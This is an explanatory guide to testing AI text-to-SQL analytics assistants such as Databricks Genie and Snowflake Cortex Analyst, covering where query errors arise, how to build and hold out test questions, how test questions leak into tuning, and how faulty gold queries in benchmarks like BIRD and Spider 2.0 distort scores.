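# How to check that an AI analytics tool's queries and charts are correct

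## How a question becomes a query and a chart, and where errors enter

An analytics assistant is a program that lets people ask a database questions in ordinary language. A language model translates a question such as "how many customers ordered in each region?" into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The program then runs the query and returns a table of results, often with a chart and a short explanation. Databricks, Snowflake and Google all sell such assistants, and some companies build their own. OpenAI's in-house assistant works over a data platform with 70,000 datasets and more than 3,500 internal users, as Xu, Suresh and Tang report in *Inside OpenAI’s in-house data agent* (2026).

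The idea of translating English questions into database queries is older than language models. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, trace comparisons between English questions and hand-written SQL back to the 1970s. Today the translation often works, and when it fails, it usually still produces a query that runs. A database checks that a query is well formed and that the tables and columns it names exist, but it cannot check that the query answers the user's question.

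### From question to chart

Genie, an assistant from the data-platform company Databricks, is a convenient example because its documentation is detailed. Before the model writes any SQL, Genie assembles the information the model will read. The core is the schema, which describes the database's tables, their columns and the links between them. Databricks' *Genie Agents concepts* also lists sample values from some columns, example queries and plain-text instructions from an expert, and the conversation so far. Many businesses also supply a semantic layer, a curated set of business definitions that specifies, for instance, which table holds the official sales figures and how to compute a return rate.

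All of this has to fit into the model's input, so the assistant selects what to include, and it can select wrongly. Lian, Li and colleagues, in *CoeusBI*, describe a production dataset at Baidu with an average of 219 columns per view (a saved query that behaves like a table), against about 11 columns per table in BIRD, a widely used public benchmark. If the assistant leaves out the right column, the model will probably use another one. Renggli, Ilyas and Rekatsinas (2025), in *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations*, write that missing input usually causes wrong answers and only sometimes missing ones.

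The model then writes the SQL (the generated query), and the assistant runs it and gets back a table (the result set). Genie's queries can only read data, and Genie retries automatically. Some assistants also check their own work. OpenAI's agent investigates when an intermediate result has zero rows, and an optional Genie feature called Inspect runs small extra queries to test filter values, date ranges and joins before finalizing an answer. Both products can run several queries in a row for open-ended questions.

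Finally, the assistant makes the result set readable. Genie writes a short summary and, for many questions, draws a chart. Both are based on the result set, so any error in it carries over to them.

Genie applies each user's access rights to the data, so two people can ask the same question and get different totals. According to Databricks' *Use a Genie space to explore business data*, the same person can also get different outputs by asking the same question twice.

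### A small example, and enough SQL to read it

A company has a table called customers with three rows: Ana and Ben, in the North region, and Cy, in the South. A second table, orders, has four rows: Ana's orders for $100 and $50, Ben's for $150 and Cy's for $60. The regions are in one table and the orders in the other, so a question about orders by region needs a join, which pairs each order with the customer who placed it:

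| customer | region | amount |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | North | $100 |
| Ana | North | $50 |
| Ben | North | $150 |
| Cy | South | $60 |

Ana now takes up two rows. To answer "how many customers ordered in each region?", a query has to group these rows by region and count the different customers in each group:

```sql
SELECT region, COUNT(DISTINCT customers.customer)
FROM customers JOIN orders ON orders.customer = customers.customer
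GROUP BY region;
```

The query correctly returns North 2, South 1. With `COUNT(*)`, which counts rows, in place of `COUNT(DISTINCT customers.customer)`, it returns North 3, South 1. Those are the numbers of orders in each region, but they appear under a heading for customers. Both queries run without a warning, so someone who doesn't already know that the North has two customers has no reason to doubt the 3.

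A filter (the `WHERE` part of a query) keeps only the rows that meet a condition. NULL marks a missing value. It causes a lot of trouble because comparing anything with NULL gives neither true nor false, so a filter drops the row. Renggli and colleagues give the example of a question about sculptures "not located in gallery 226". The reference query returns nothing, although the database contains a sculpture with no recorded location. It's unclear from the question whether that sculpture belongs in the answer.

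`COUNT(*)` counts every row, while `COUNT(column)` skips rows where that column is NULL, as PostgreSQL's *Aggregate Functions* explains. The type of join also affects the count. An ordinary join drops customers without orders. A left join keeps them and fills the order columns with NULL, as PostgreSQL's *Joins Between Tables* shows with a city missing from one of two tables. Suppose the company had a fourth customer, Dee, in the South, who has never ordered. With a left join, even `COUNT(DISTINCT customers.customer)` would return 2 for the South because it would include Dee.

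### Four levels of success

"The query is correct" can mean at least four things:

1. The query runs. The database accepts it and returns a result set.
2. It matches a reference. Its result set agrees with that of a gold query, SQL that a person has written or approved as the right translation of the question.
3. It computes what the question says.
4. It computes what the asker meant.

The `COUNT(*)` query runs but fails the other three. If the test data lacked Ana's $50 order, both queries would return North 2, South 1, and the `COUNT(*)` query would match the gold query's result while still counting the wrong thing. A correct query can also fail the comparison if the gold query has a mistake in it. A match is therefore evidence that a query is correct, but how strong that evidence is depends on the test data and the gold query. The same limits apply to most published scores, which report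 execution accuracy, the share of test questions on which the two result sets match.

The wording of a question can also differ from what the asker meant. Someone preparing a quarterly report may want customers who ordered this quarter but forget to type that condition. *Text to SQL*, by the database consultant Pinal Dave (2026), gives the example of a head of sales who uses "customers" to mean accounts. When the wording leaves part of the calculation undecided, the assistant cannot resolve it through skill at SQL.

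Each of the usual checks can catch errors at only some of these levels. Executing the query shows little more than that it runs. Comparing result sets shows whether the query agrees with the reference on one set of data, and repeating the comparison on other data better tests whether it matches the question as worded. Finding out what the asker meant generally requires knowing the business or asking them.

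### Where the errors enter

With recent models, badly formed SQL is no longer the main problem in most settings. *UniQL* (2026), a benchmark that covers many vendors' variants of SQL, analyzes the failures of its best performer, Claude Sonnet 4.5. For most variants, the most common errors were wrong values or filters and wrong tables, columns or joins, in queries with a plausible overall structure. In *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026), nearly all the execution errors with Claude Opus 4.6 were timeouts. The other failures were queries that ran but returned unintended results.

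The simplest error is querying the wrong table. Real databases accumulate near-duplicates, and Dave lists a typical set: Customers, CustomersNew, Customer_Master, a view of current customers and a backup from 2019. Xu and colleagues quote an OpenAI employee with the same complaint about tables that differ in whether they include logged-out users. In the small example, an otherwise correct query would return North 1, South 2 if it used an old copy of the customers table in which Ben still lives in the South.

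Joins that duplicate rows are harder to spot, and they do more damage to sums than to counts. Google Cloud's *Understanding symmetric aggregates* gives an example of three orders worth $124.84 in total. Joining them to a table with one row per item repeats each order's total once for every item in it, so the sum comes out at $223.44. Because the orders have different numbers of items, the wrong sum isn't a simple multiple of the right one, which would be easier to notice. There are many chances to make this mistake. In one business line at Baidu, Lian and colleagues found joins in 90.8% of the gold queries.

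A filter can be missing, too loose or slightly misspelt. If the orders table recorded cancellations and Ben had cancelled his order, a query with no filter to exclude cancelled orders would still count him. Ipeirotis and Zheng saw filters that were too loose in their user study. Asked how many authors have the name Adam, four of the ten people using an assistant submitted a query that also matched the surname Adams, and got 39 instead of 21. *SQLens* (2025) describes a query with two faults. Its filter contains the wrong value, so it returns 0 instead of 26. With the filter corrected, it returns 23, because the join is also wrong. I expect most users would question the 0, but the 23 is closer to the right answer and much more likely to end up in a report.

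A query can cover the wrong dates. The PostgreSQL wiki's *Don't Do This* explains that the SQL condition `BETWEEN '2018-06-01' AND '2018-06-08'` includes timestamps at midnight at the start of 8 June but none later that day. If Cy had placed the $60 order on the last afternoon of the period, the South would be missing from the result, because grouping returns no row for a region with no matching orders. If the user gives no period and doesn't answer a clarifying question, OpenAI's agent uses a default such as the last seven or 30 days, which may be sensible but not what the user had in mind.

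Business definitions are probably the largest source of errors, since a schema doesn't contain them. Revenue can be gross or net, before or after refunds, and a company can count it at order, shipment or payment. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics* (Rumiantsau and Fokeev, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on 100 questions about a retail database, first with only the schema and then with a short document of definitions added. On the 99 questions that could be scored, the models' accuracy rose from 45.5–50.5% to 67.7–68.7%. Typical mistakes without the document included adding up daily stock counts as if they were sales, which inflated inventory roughly a thousandfold, and reading "last quarter" relative to today when the data ended in 2009.

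The test may overstate that gain. Both researchers work at Cube, which sells semantic layers, and they deliberately included questions that depend on the dataset's conventions, so a model without the document could give a defensible answer and still fail. The models also had one attempt each and couldn't look at the data, where they would quickly have found the 2009 end date. Even with the definitions, nearly a third of the answers were wrong, so a semantic layer doesn't remove the need for testing.

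The tool draws the chart last, from the query's results. Wrong results don't make the chart look wrong, since a bar chart of 3 and 1 looks as tidy as one of 2 and 1. Drawing the chart can also introduce errors, such as a misleading axis, even when the results are correct.

### Why an error message is safer than a wrong number

*TAHOE* (2026) classifies failures by how they can be detected. The database rejects a query with a syntax error, but a query with a semantic error runs and returns the wrong data, and detecting that takes either a known right answer or a person who checks. A user who gets an error message has no number to act on, so they rephrase the question or go to an analyst, and lose mostly time. A user who gets a plausible wrong number continues as if it were right. Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL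 Generation*, call these wrong answers "deceptive failures" and argue that an assistant should sometimes decline to answer, because a visible refusal at least gives the user a chance to correct the problem.

*Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) reports that queries returning only zeros, NULLs or no rows were a common class of error across the models tested. An attentive user may notice such a result, but an empty table can also be the correct answer, and Genie returns an empty response when the user lacks permission to see the data. The user therefore can't tell from an empty result alone whether the query was wrong.

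Wrong answers often look plausible. In Ipeirotis and Zheng's study, 20 people who knew SQL each worked on 12 questions, half of them with an assistant based on GPT-4o and half writing SQL by hand. Of the assistant group's 65 wrong answers, 34 came from queries that ran without errors and returned a plausible result. Excluding one session in which the system kept timing out, it was 34 of 54. The model dates from 2024 and the sample is small, so the exact share won't carry over to current products. The same kind of error accounted for 26 of the 43 wrong answers in the group writing by hand, so it isn't unique to AI-written SQL. But an analyst who wrote the query knows what is in it, while many users of an assistant never read the SQL and couldn't judge it if they did.

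Automatic retries further increase the share of failures that produce no error message. An assistant that tries again after every error message will get rid of most visible failures, but some of the retried queries will run and return wrong results. A low rate of error messages is therefore weak evidence of quality.

Dave, a consultant, describes three companies that gave such a tool to their business users and quietly stopped using it within a few months. Once an analyst had traced one odd number to the wrong table, people felt they had to have every answer checked, so it was quicker to ask the analyst in the first place. Dave gives this as the reason they stopped, rather than the tool's overall accuracy. The account is based on Dave's experience and includes no measurements.

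## Choosing the test questions and keeping them held out

A test measures how well an assistant performs on questions like the ones in the test. The score will be too high if those questions are easier than the ones people ask in practice, or if the builders have already adjusted the assistant to the test questions. Readers can't detect either problem from the score alone.

### Where to get the questions

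The best test questions are ones that people have really asked. If the assistant is already in use, its logs contain them. Databricks' *Test and monitor a Genie Agent* explains that Genie's monitoring page lists every question and that managers can filter the list by date, user or rating. The test should include both questions that users marked as wrong and a random sample of the rest, because users often miss a plausible wrong number and the sample will include errors that nobody reported.

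Logs are incomplete, though, because someone who got a bad answer about refunds from the assistant may take later refund questions to an analyst. Analysts' recent emails and tickets are a good place to look for those questions.

A new assistant has no logs to draw test questions from. In *Best Practices for Evaluating Cortex Agents*, Reini, Botwick and Orimoloye recommend asking future users to draft questions or, better, letting them try a prototype and collecting what they ask. In *How to Build Production-Ready Genie Spaces, and Build Trust Along the Way*, Pareek and Lind advise having users and subject experts write the questions before anyone starts building. Someone who has already studied the tables will probably ask questions that the tables can answer, using the tables' vocabulary. Asking users "What did you last ask an analyst?" is likely to produce more realistic questions than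 asking "What would you ask?"

### What the set should cover

A random sample will consist mostly of common questions, which are often easy. The usual remedy is to stratify, which means sorting the questions into groups and drawing some from each. Snowflake (2024) sorted 150 internal test questions into filtering (such as the ten clients with the most purchases last month), aggregation (such as revenue from book sales over two weeks) and trends (such as product lines whose revenue rose for five days in a row). codecentric's *Reliable by Design* (2026) describes a test suite for Genie that groups questions by difficulty and by the kind of SQL they need, with joins across three or more tables counted as hard. Grouping by table or business area also helps, since an assistant can answer every sales question correctly and still pick the wrong table for inventory questions.

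Stratifying the test questions can make the overall score differ from the accuracy users experience. Suppose 80% of real questions are simple counts and filters, 15% need several tables and 5% are about trends, and the test has 20 questions of each type. An assistant that gets 19, 16 and 10 of them right scores 45 out of 60, or 75%. Weighted by how often people ask each type, its accuracy is 0.80 × 95% + 0.15 × 80% + 0.05 × 50% = 90.5%. The weighted figure is the better estimate for users, but a team should also report each group's score, because the weighted figure doesn't show that half the trend answers are wrong.

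Many real questions are follow-ups. After asking for customers by region, a user may type "and last year?", which makes sense only together with the first question. The built-in tests for Genie and for Snowflake's assistant, Cortex Analyst, run every question on its own, so they don't cover follow-ups. Conversations are also harder than single questions. On *BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo et al., 2026), a benchmark of database tasks that require interaction, GPT-5 completed 8.67% of the tasks in one setting and 17.00% in another. Newer models probably do better, but a company that wants to know how well its own tool handles conversations will have to script them itself. The codecentric test suite already sends its questions to Genie through a programming interface, and a team could send follow-ups the same way.

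The set also needs questions that the data cannot answer. Snowflake's *Cortex Agent evaluations* gives the example of asking a business assistant about the weather in New York, where the right response is to decline and say what the assistant can do. A harder question would be "Which region is most profitable?" when the database has order amounts but no costs, because an assistant can return revenue and call it profit. Genie's standard test mode scores only questions that have a gold query, so someone has to grade the refusals by hand.

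People word the same question differently. Databricks recommends two to four phrasings of each test question, all with the same gold query. A Genie agent can hold up to 500 test questions, enough for 125 different questions with four phrasings each. The phrasings aren't independent evidence, because an assistant without the company's definition of revenue will fail all four phrasings of a revenue question. Reporting how many questions the assistant gets right in every phrasing is more informative than counting each phrasing separately.

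### What synthetic questions add and distort

A language model can write test questions in minutes. Snowflake offers this for its agents, generating the questions from the agent's configuration. These questions can fill gaps in the test set, such as tables that nobody has asked about yet or rare cases like customers without orders.

The weakness of generated questions is that they come from the same material the assistant reads. Pareek and Lind mention users who ask about "bioengineering companies" when the value in the database is "biotechnology". A model that writes questions from the database will probably use "biotechnology", so the test will never show that "bioengineering" fails. For the same reason, generated questions are unlikely to reveal a business definition that is missing from the configuration. They also tend to be complete, whereas people forget to mention the period or the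 region.

Reini and colleagues warn that a test set built without users is less representative and that this should affect how a company deploys the assistant. If a team uses synthetic questions, it should at least score them separately from real ones.

### One set for tuning, another for the verdict

Pareek and Lind's example shows why one set of test questions isn't enough. They built a Genie assistant for marketing data and tested it on 13 questions. At first the tables had names like "cmp", and Genie answered none of the questions correctly. With clear names, declared links between the tables and sample values, it got 54% right. Adding example queries that defined metrics such as the click-through rate raised this to 77%. Adding written rules, such as what counts as a "high" rate and which test campaigns to exclude, raised it to 100%.

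Each round of fixes addressed failures on the same 13 questions. Much of the improvement is surely real, since clear table names help with almost any question, and Pareek and Lind say variations of the metric questions worked too. But they give no score on questions they hadn't used for the fixes, so the 100% doesn't show how well Genie would do on new ones. They do go on to testing with users. Reini and colleagues treat a score of 100% as a typical sign that the questions are too easy, with a risk of overfitting, which means fitting the assistant to the test at the expense of everything else.

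The team splits the test questions into a tuning set and a held-out set. It runs the tuning set as often as it likes, reads every failure and fixes what it can. It doesn't look at the held-out set until the assistant is finished, then runs it once as the final evaluation. If the team then fixes the held-out failures too, that set has become a second tuning set, and the next final evaluation needs new questions.

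All phrasings of a question have to go on the same side of the split between tuning and held-out questions. Business definitions can legitimately affect both sides. If a tuning question leads the team to define click-through rate properly, held-out questions about click-through rate will get easier, but so will real users' questions. A change is a problem when it helps a test question but wouldn't help a comparable new one. The simplest way to avoid this is to draw the held-out questions from logs dated after the last change to the assistant.

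Repeatedly testing on the same questions and keeping the best version inflates the score, even if nobody reads the failures. Suppose a team tests ten versions of an assistant on the same 50 questions, and all ten have a true accuracy of 80%. Each version's score typically varies by about 6 percentage points by chance (√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.057). If this variation were independent between versions, the best of the ten would score about 88% on average. Real versions fail on many of the same questions, so the inflation is smaller, but it doesn't disappear.

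### How test questions leak into the assistant

The most direct leak happens when someone saves a failed test question as an example query. According to Microsoft's *Example queries*, the assistant in Microsoft Fabric, a data platform, looks up the most relevant example queries for each new question, typically four, and passes them to the model. If one of them is the test question with its gold query, the model only has to copy that query. A reworded version of the question helps nearly as much.

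In Databricks Genie, it is easy to put a test question among the examples Genie learns from. The menu on each response has "Add as instruction", which saves the question and its SQL as an example, next to "Add as benchmark", which saves the question as a test. Databricks keeps the benchmark questions out of what Genie reads, but Genie can still read a benchmark question if someone has also saved it as an instruction.

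The assistant's author can also leak information between its setup and the test questions. Databricks' *Curate an effective Genie Agent* suggests that authors question the assistant themselves, correct it until it is reliable, and add questions they have reviewed as benchmarks. These benchmarks make a useful regression test, which shows whether a later change breaks something that used to work, but they are a biased measure of accuracy because the author may already have fixed the assistant's answers to them. An author who also wrote the assistant's instructions knows which terms they define and will tend to use those terms in the questions. Someone else should choose and keep the held-out questions.

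Automatic tuning does the same thing faster. After a benchmark run, a tool called Genie Code can compare Genie's answers with the expected results and suggest changes to the instructions. If adopted, these changes can bring information from the test questions into Genie's context, even though the questions themselves never enter it directly.

Snowflake's Cortex Analyst uses one collection of verified queries both to guide the model in normal use and to test it. A verified query is a question stored with approved SQL, and the built-in test accepts no other kind of question. According to Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst evaluations*, the software makes a temporary copy of the semantic view (Snowflake's form of semantic layer) for each test and removes the selected verified queries from it, so the model can't look up the answers. The other verified queries stay in the copy and still guide the model.

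The choice of test queries affects what the score means. If a company with 40 verified queries tests all of them, Cortex Analyst works without any of its usual examples, so the score may well be lower than in normal use. If the company tests ten and leaves the other 30 in place, conditions are closer to normal, but any of the 30 that reword a tested query will inflate the score. Four runs with a different ten each time would test every query once and keep 30 examples in place each time.

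Removing a query also doesn't remove anything people have already added to the semantic view from it. Snowflake's *Optimize an existing semantic view or model with verified queries* gives the example "How many active users did we have last month?" The software can extract the definition of "active" from the verified SQL and suggest it as a filter for the semantic view. If someone accepts the suggestion, the filter stays in the temporary copy after the query is removed. An "Improve" button beside the test score starts this process from the test's failures. Snowflake (2026) describes an automated version that analyzes up to 50 verified queries and displays scores from before and after the changes. The second score comes after the software has learned from those queries, so it isn't a held-out result.

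Verified queries are therefore a good tuning set. A company that wants a fair result from Snowflake's own test can keep its held-out questions in a separate file, add them as verified queries just before the final run, and select all of them. It should also check that the held-out questions don't resemble existing verified queries, because Snowflake suggests frequent user questions from the logs as new verified queries, according to its *Suggestions for semantic models and views*.

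Fabric makes it easier to keep test questions separate from the agent's example queries, because its test reads them from a separate table or CSV file that anyone can keep closed until the end. The file has a column of questions and a column of expected answers. In Microsoft's example, the question is the total sales in Canadian dollars for January 2013, and the expected answer is 46,117.30. Because the file stores answers but no SQL, it goes out of date if the underlying data change. Fabric also has a validator that reports a "success rate" for the example queries. That rate describes the quality of examples the assistant already uses, not its accuracy on new questions.

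### What the public benchmarks contain

Vendors often quote scores on public benchmarks, which are shared sets of questions with gold queries for comparing systems. Spider, released in 2018, is the oldest still in common use and has about 10,000 questions on 200 mostly small databases. By 2024 the top systems had scored above 90% on it, so it no longer distinguishes between good systems.

BIRD has 12,751 question–SQL pairs on 95 larger databases with messier values, according to its paper, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*. Most entries on its leaderboard receive a written hint with each question, such as that a certain loan condition requires the account type to be "owner". Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL* reports a best leaderboard score of 82% in 2026. BIRD has a separate track for single models without elaborate software around them, which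 Google Cloud describes as a measure of the model's own ability. In June 2026, Google's Gemini-SQL2 scored 80.04% on this track, against about 72.8% for GPT-5.5 and 70.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*.

A model that Thinking Machines trained specially for SQL reached 92.97% on a subset of BIRD with corrected gold queries, just above the human score of 92.96%. The human score comes from the original BIRD, whose gold queries contain many mistakes, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. The training questions also came from BIRD, so the test resembled the model's training data more than a company's own data would.

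Spider 2.0 is meant to resemble company data. Its databases often have more than 1,000 columns, and a correct query can be over 100 lines long. The most widely used version, Spider 2.0-Snow, has 547 questions. In May 2026, the best entry on the leaderboard in XLANG Lab's *Spider 2.0* scored 90.31%.

Two further benchmarks try to avoid questions that models may have seen in training. BEAVER takes its questions and queries from the logs of private data warehouses. LiveSQLBench adds new material over time, and its large version has 480 tasks on 18 databases with about 1,000 columns each. It also includes business rules that change, which older benchmarks lack.

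When test questions are public, it is hard to rule out that a system was trained on them. In December 2024, XLANG Lab released all the Spider 2.0 questions and their gold answers so that people could score their own systems. It also released a small part of the gold SQL and asked people not to use it for training, but outsiders can't check whether every developer complied. Even without training on the answers, developers can repeatedly change their systems and test them on the published questions. Thinking Machines notes that developers typically tune the software around the model to a particular benchmark.

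### How far the scores carry over

A system that scores over 90% on one set of databases can score far lower on another. In *Spider 2.0*, Lei et al. (2025) tested an agent based on OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model. It solved 91.2% of the tasks on Spider, 73.0% on BIRD and 21.3% on Spider 2.0. The best systems have since closed most of the gap on Spider 2.0.

A benchmark score also measures a whole system, not just the model in it. On Spider 2.0-Snow, the model DeepSeek-R1 scored 10.55% in the benchmark's basic agent and 63.80% in a more elaborate system called DSR-SQL. A buyer who knows only which model a product uses therefore can't tell which score to expect.

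BIRD's hints raise scores in a way a company may not be able to reproduce. On the 2024 leaderboard, an IBM system scored 67.86% with hints and 57.13% without them. A good semantic layer provides some of the same information, but each hint is written for one question. Company schemas are also often larger than BIRD's, as at Baidu.

The most quoted evidence that scores don't carry over is Snowflake's report from August 2024. GPT-4o answered 51% of the company's 150 internal questions correctly, while top systems scored above 90% on Spider. Snowflake published the report to promote Cortex Analyst, which scored over 90% on the same internal questions. Some of the difference arose because Cortex Analyst had information that GPT-4o lacked, such as the company's definition of forecast accuracy, which GPT-4o had to guess. The test also used single views with the data already joined, so it largely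 avoided the joins between tables that appear in most queries at Baidu. GPT-4o's score at another company could be higher or lower than 51%, and the model is long out of date.

Rumiantsau and Fokeev's more recent test supports the same conclusion. Given only the schema, Claude Opus 4.7 got about half of their questions right, although the slightly older Opus 4.6 scores about 71% on BIRD. The comparison isn't exact, because they chose questions that depend on local conventions. But a company's own questions also depend on its conventions, and no public benchmark contains them. A company can use public scores to drop weak systems from a shortlist, but it has to test the remaining ones on its own held-out questions to estimate how often they will be right.

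## Writing the gold queries and finding the errors in them

Each test question needs a gold query, and the people who write gold queries make many of the same mistakes as the assistant. When experts reviewed parts of two widely used public benchmarks, they found faults in more than half of the items. A company's own gold queries probably contain faults too, and those faults will distort the assistant's score until someone finds them.

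### From a question to a gold query

Suppose a company wants to test an AI analytics tool with the question "How many customers ordered in each region last quarter?" Before anyone writes SQL, the test's author should go through the wording with the data's owner, the person responsible for those tables. Do cancelled orders count? Does "quarter" mean the calendar quarter or the financial one? If a customer has moved from North to South, which region does an old order belong to? These are open choices, decisions about the calculation that the wording doesn't settle. For each one, the author either rewrites the question to settle it or records the owner's answer in a note next to the gold query.

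One person then writes the SQL. A second person gets the question and the notes, but not the first query, and writes their own. They run both queries on the same data. If the results differ, either someone has made a mistake or the notes leave something unspecified, and they resolve it before adding the question to the test.

Two annotators can write matching queries that are both wrong. BIRD's annotators worked double-blind and experts reviewed the results, yet *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found many errors that this process had missed. In a database about Californian schools, for example, the rtype column separates schools from school districts. The documentation labels the column "unuseful", and several gold queries for questions about schools leave it out. Two annotators who rely on the same documentation will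 make the same mistake, so comparing their queries won't reveal it, but someone who works with the data every day might well notice it.

Zhu, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, corrected about 2,500 items from BIRD's training set with a checklist that would suit a company's own queries just as well. In shortened form:

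- **Question:** Can the database answer it? Does it have only one reading? Is it clear which columns to return and whether to remove duplicates?
- **Supplied knowledge:** Is it relevant, and does it agree with the question? One question asked for "at least 200 movies" while the supplied hint gave the condition as "> 200".
- **SQL:** Does it return exactly the requested columns? Are the joins, filters and groups right? Does it handle ties, duplicates and missing values?

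Ties and missing values are easy to overlook. If a query for the movie with the most ratings ends in `LIMIT 1`, it returns one movie even when three tie for first place. A query for the range of basketball players' body mass index returns the wrong range if the table stores an unknown weight as 0.

A second expert then checked each correction, and 16.2% of the first-round corrections failed. Some items took four rounds. These were SQL experts who knew they were looking for mistakes, so a company shouldn't rely on a single careful author. Human annotation is expensive, at $100 per item according to Kang's slides *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks Are Broken*.

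A gold query's stored answer can also go out of date. *Spider2 Under the Microscope* (Emergence AI, 2026) examined 32 questions on which results failed to match the stored answers of Spider 2.0-Snow. It attributed 20 mismatches to data that had changed since the answers were stored. In one case, a count of users had gone from 465 to 467. Another eight came from differences between database products or from databases no longer available, and only four from errors in the queries. A company can avoid the problem of changing data by keeping a frozen copy for testing and running both the gold query and the generated query on it.

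Changes to the schema or to business definitions need a separate check. If someone renames a column, the gold query stops with an error, but if the finance department decides that revenue now excludes refunds, the old query still runs and returns the old figure. To find the affected queries, the author can search the notes for every query that depends on the definition of revenue.

### What the audit of BIRD and Spider 2.0 found

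Jin and colleagues looked for annotation errors, meaning faults in a test item's question, supplied knowledge or gold query. First, a language-model program named SAR-Agent reviewed every item. Two of the four researchers then independently checked each flagged item, and all four discussed the disagreements. Finally, they searched other items on the same databases for the same faults, and for BIRD they added errors that SQL experts at the company Arcwise had found earlier.

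They found annotation errors in 263 of 498 items (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD. In Spider 2.0-Snow they could check only the 121 items with public gold queries, and 76 of those (62.8%) had errors. They sorted the errors into four patterns, and an item can show more than one:

| Pattern | BIRD Mini-Dev (263 faulty items) | Spider 2.0-Snow (76 faulty items) |
|---|---|---|
| SQL doesn't match the question | 77 | 37 |
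| SQL doesn't fit the data or schema | 152 | 44 |
| Wrong knowledge of the subject | 28 | 9 |
| Ambiguous question or unclear output | 78 | 18 |

**The SQL doesn't match the question.** A Spider 2.0 question asks for the weather within 5 km of latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf. The database function expects longitude first, but the annotator put latitude first, so the gold query looks for weather in northern Ukraine.

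**SQL doesn't fit the data.** A BIRD question asks what percentage of the playing cards without a power value are in French. The gold query joins the cards to a table with one row per translation, so a card with five translations counts five times. The query returns 13.0%, but the right answer is 48.0%.

**Wrong knowledge of the subject.** Another BIRD question asks about enrollment in grades 1 through 12. The supplied knowledge equates this with "K-12", and the gold query uses the K-12 enrollment column. The K stands for kindergarten, so the figures also include kindergartners.

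**Unclear output.** One question is which driver had the slowest time on the third lap of the French Grand Prix. It doesn't specify whether to return the driver's ID number or name. The gold query returns the ID, so an assistant that returns the right driver's name fails.

The last example has another fault. The database stores lap times as text, so an 11-minute lap sorts before a 2-minute one. No third lap in the data was long enough to expose this, so Jin and colleagues added an invented 11-minute lap to make queries with this mistake fail.

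The error rates include errors that don't necessarily cause wrong verdicts. For several medical questions, the supplied knowledge defines a patient's age as the current year minus the year of birth, which can be a year too high. Jin and colleagues reasonably count this as an error, but an assistant that follows the supplied formula will still match the gold query.

### What automatic reviewers catch and miss

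SAR-Agent, which runs on OpenAI's o3 model, writes a small query to test one aspect of the gold query, then uses the result to choose the next test, for up to 30 rounds. For the question about French cards, it first counted the cards without a power value and got 31,053. It then counted the rows after the join and got 128,569, which showed that the join repeated cards. Next it counted the distinct cards with a French translation, 14,892, and divided this by 31,053 to get 48.0%. Finally, it wrote a report explaining the error and suggesting a correction.

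SAR-Agent's reports were usually right. On BIRD Mini-Dev, it flagged 274 items and the researchers confirmed 228 (83%). On Spider 2.0-Snow, they confirmed 70 of 79 (89%). A review cost $0.44 per item on BIRD and $1.11 on Spider, a small fraction of the $100 Kang gives for human annotation.

It is less clear how many errors SAR-Agent misses. It found 138 of the 161 errors (85.7%) that Arcwise's experts had reported in BIRD Mini-Dev. But when Zhu and colleagues ran it on BIRD's training set and had experts check every item, it caught only 24.5% of the errors. The two tests used different items, and Arcwise's list may have contained mainly the more obvious errors. Since Jin and colleagues didn't fully review the items that SAR-Agent had passed, their figure of 52.8% may well be too low.

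Jin and colleagues propose a workflow called SAPAR, in which SAR-Agent reviews each new item, the annotator revises it if there is a problem, and an expert decides when the two disagree. An item skips expert review if SAR-Agent finds no fault in it. If a company used this workflow with a detection rate as low as Zhu and colleagues measured, most faulty items would get through. In Zhu and colleagues' study, experts investigated each item before reading the model's report, which is slower but doesn't depend on the model detecting the error.

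Simpler automatic checks are also worth running. *Text-to-SQL Dataset Quality Assessment* (Sabadosh and Kotsovsky, 2026) audited all 11,840 items of the original Spider, checking the database's structure, the query's syntax, whether the query runs, known bad patterns in SQL, and the query's meaning. Of the gold queries, 99.97% ran, so checking whether they ran found almost no errors. A rule that looks for joins without a proper condition flagged 17 queries, and all 17 were wrong. One returned 18,228 players instead of 13. Another rule finds queries that count without grouping, such as a gold query for "transactions per account" that returns one total for all accounts next to an arbitrary account number. These rules take milliseconds per query.

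To check meaning, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged every item, and both called 1,132 items incorrect. Sabadosh and Kotsovsky reviewed a random 212 of these and confirmed a definite error in 130 (61%). Most of the others had smaller problems, such as not removing duplicates, and only seven were false alarms. If the 61% holds for all 1,132, Spider has about 690 definite errors of this kind, or 6% of its items, before counting the many items on which the two models disagreed. Both models also accepted two gold queries that wrongly returned an empty value because of mismatched capitalization, which anyone who ran the queries and looked at the results would have noticed.

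### How a wrong gold query distorts the score

In the small customer database, the correct query returned 2 customers for the North, and a query that counted rows returned 3. If the annotator made the row-counting mistake in the gold query, the test would fail an assistant that correctly answers 2 (a false fail) and pass one that makes the same mistake and answers 3 (a false pass).

Suppose a test has 100 questions, and 20 of the gold queries return wrong results. System A is good and never makes the annotator's mistakes. System B is weaker and often does:

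| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 80 sound items | 72 | 64 |
| Right answers on the 20 faulty items | 18 | 5 |
| Annotator's mistake repeated on the faulty items | 0 | 15 |
| True accuracy | 90% | 69% |
| Measured accuracy | 72% | 79% |

B scores seven points higher than A on this test, although A is really 21 points better. In general, the measured accuracy is (1 − f) × a + f × r, where f is the share of faulty gold queries, a is the system's accuracy on the sound items and r is how often it reproduces the annotator's wrong result. A perfect system would score 80% on this test, and a system could score higher only by reproducing some of the annotator's wrong results.

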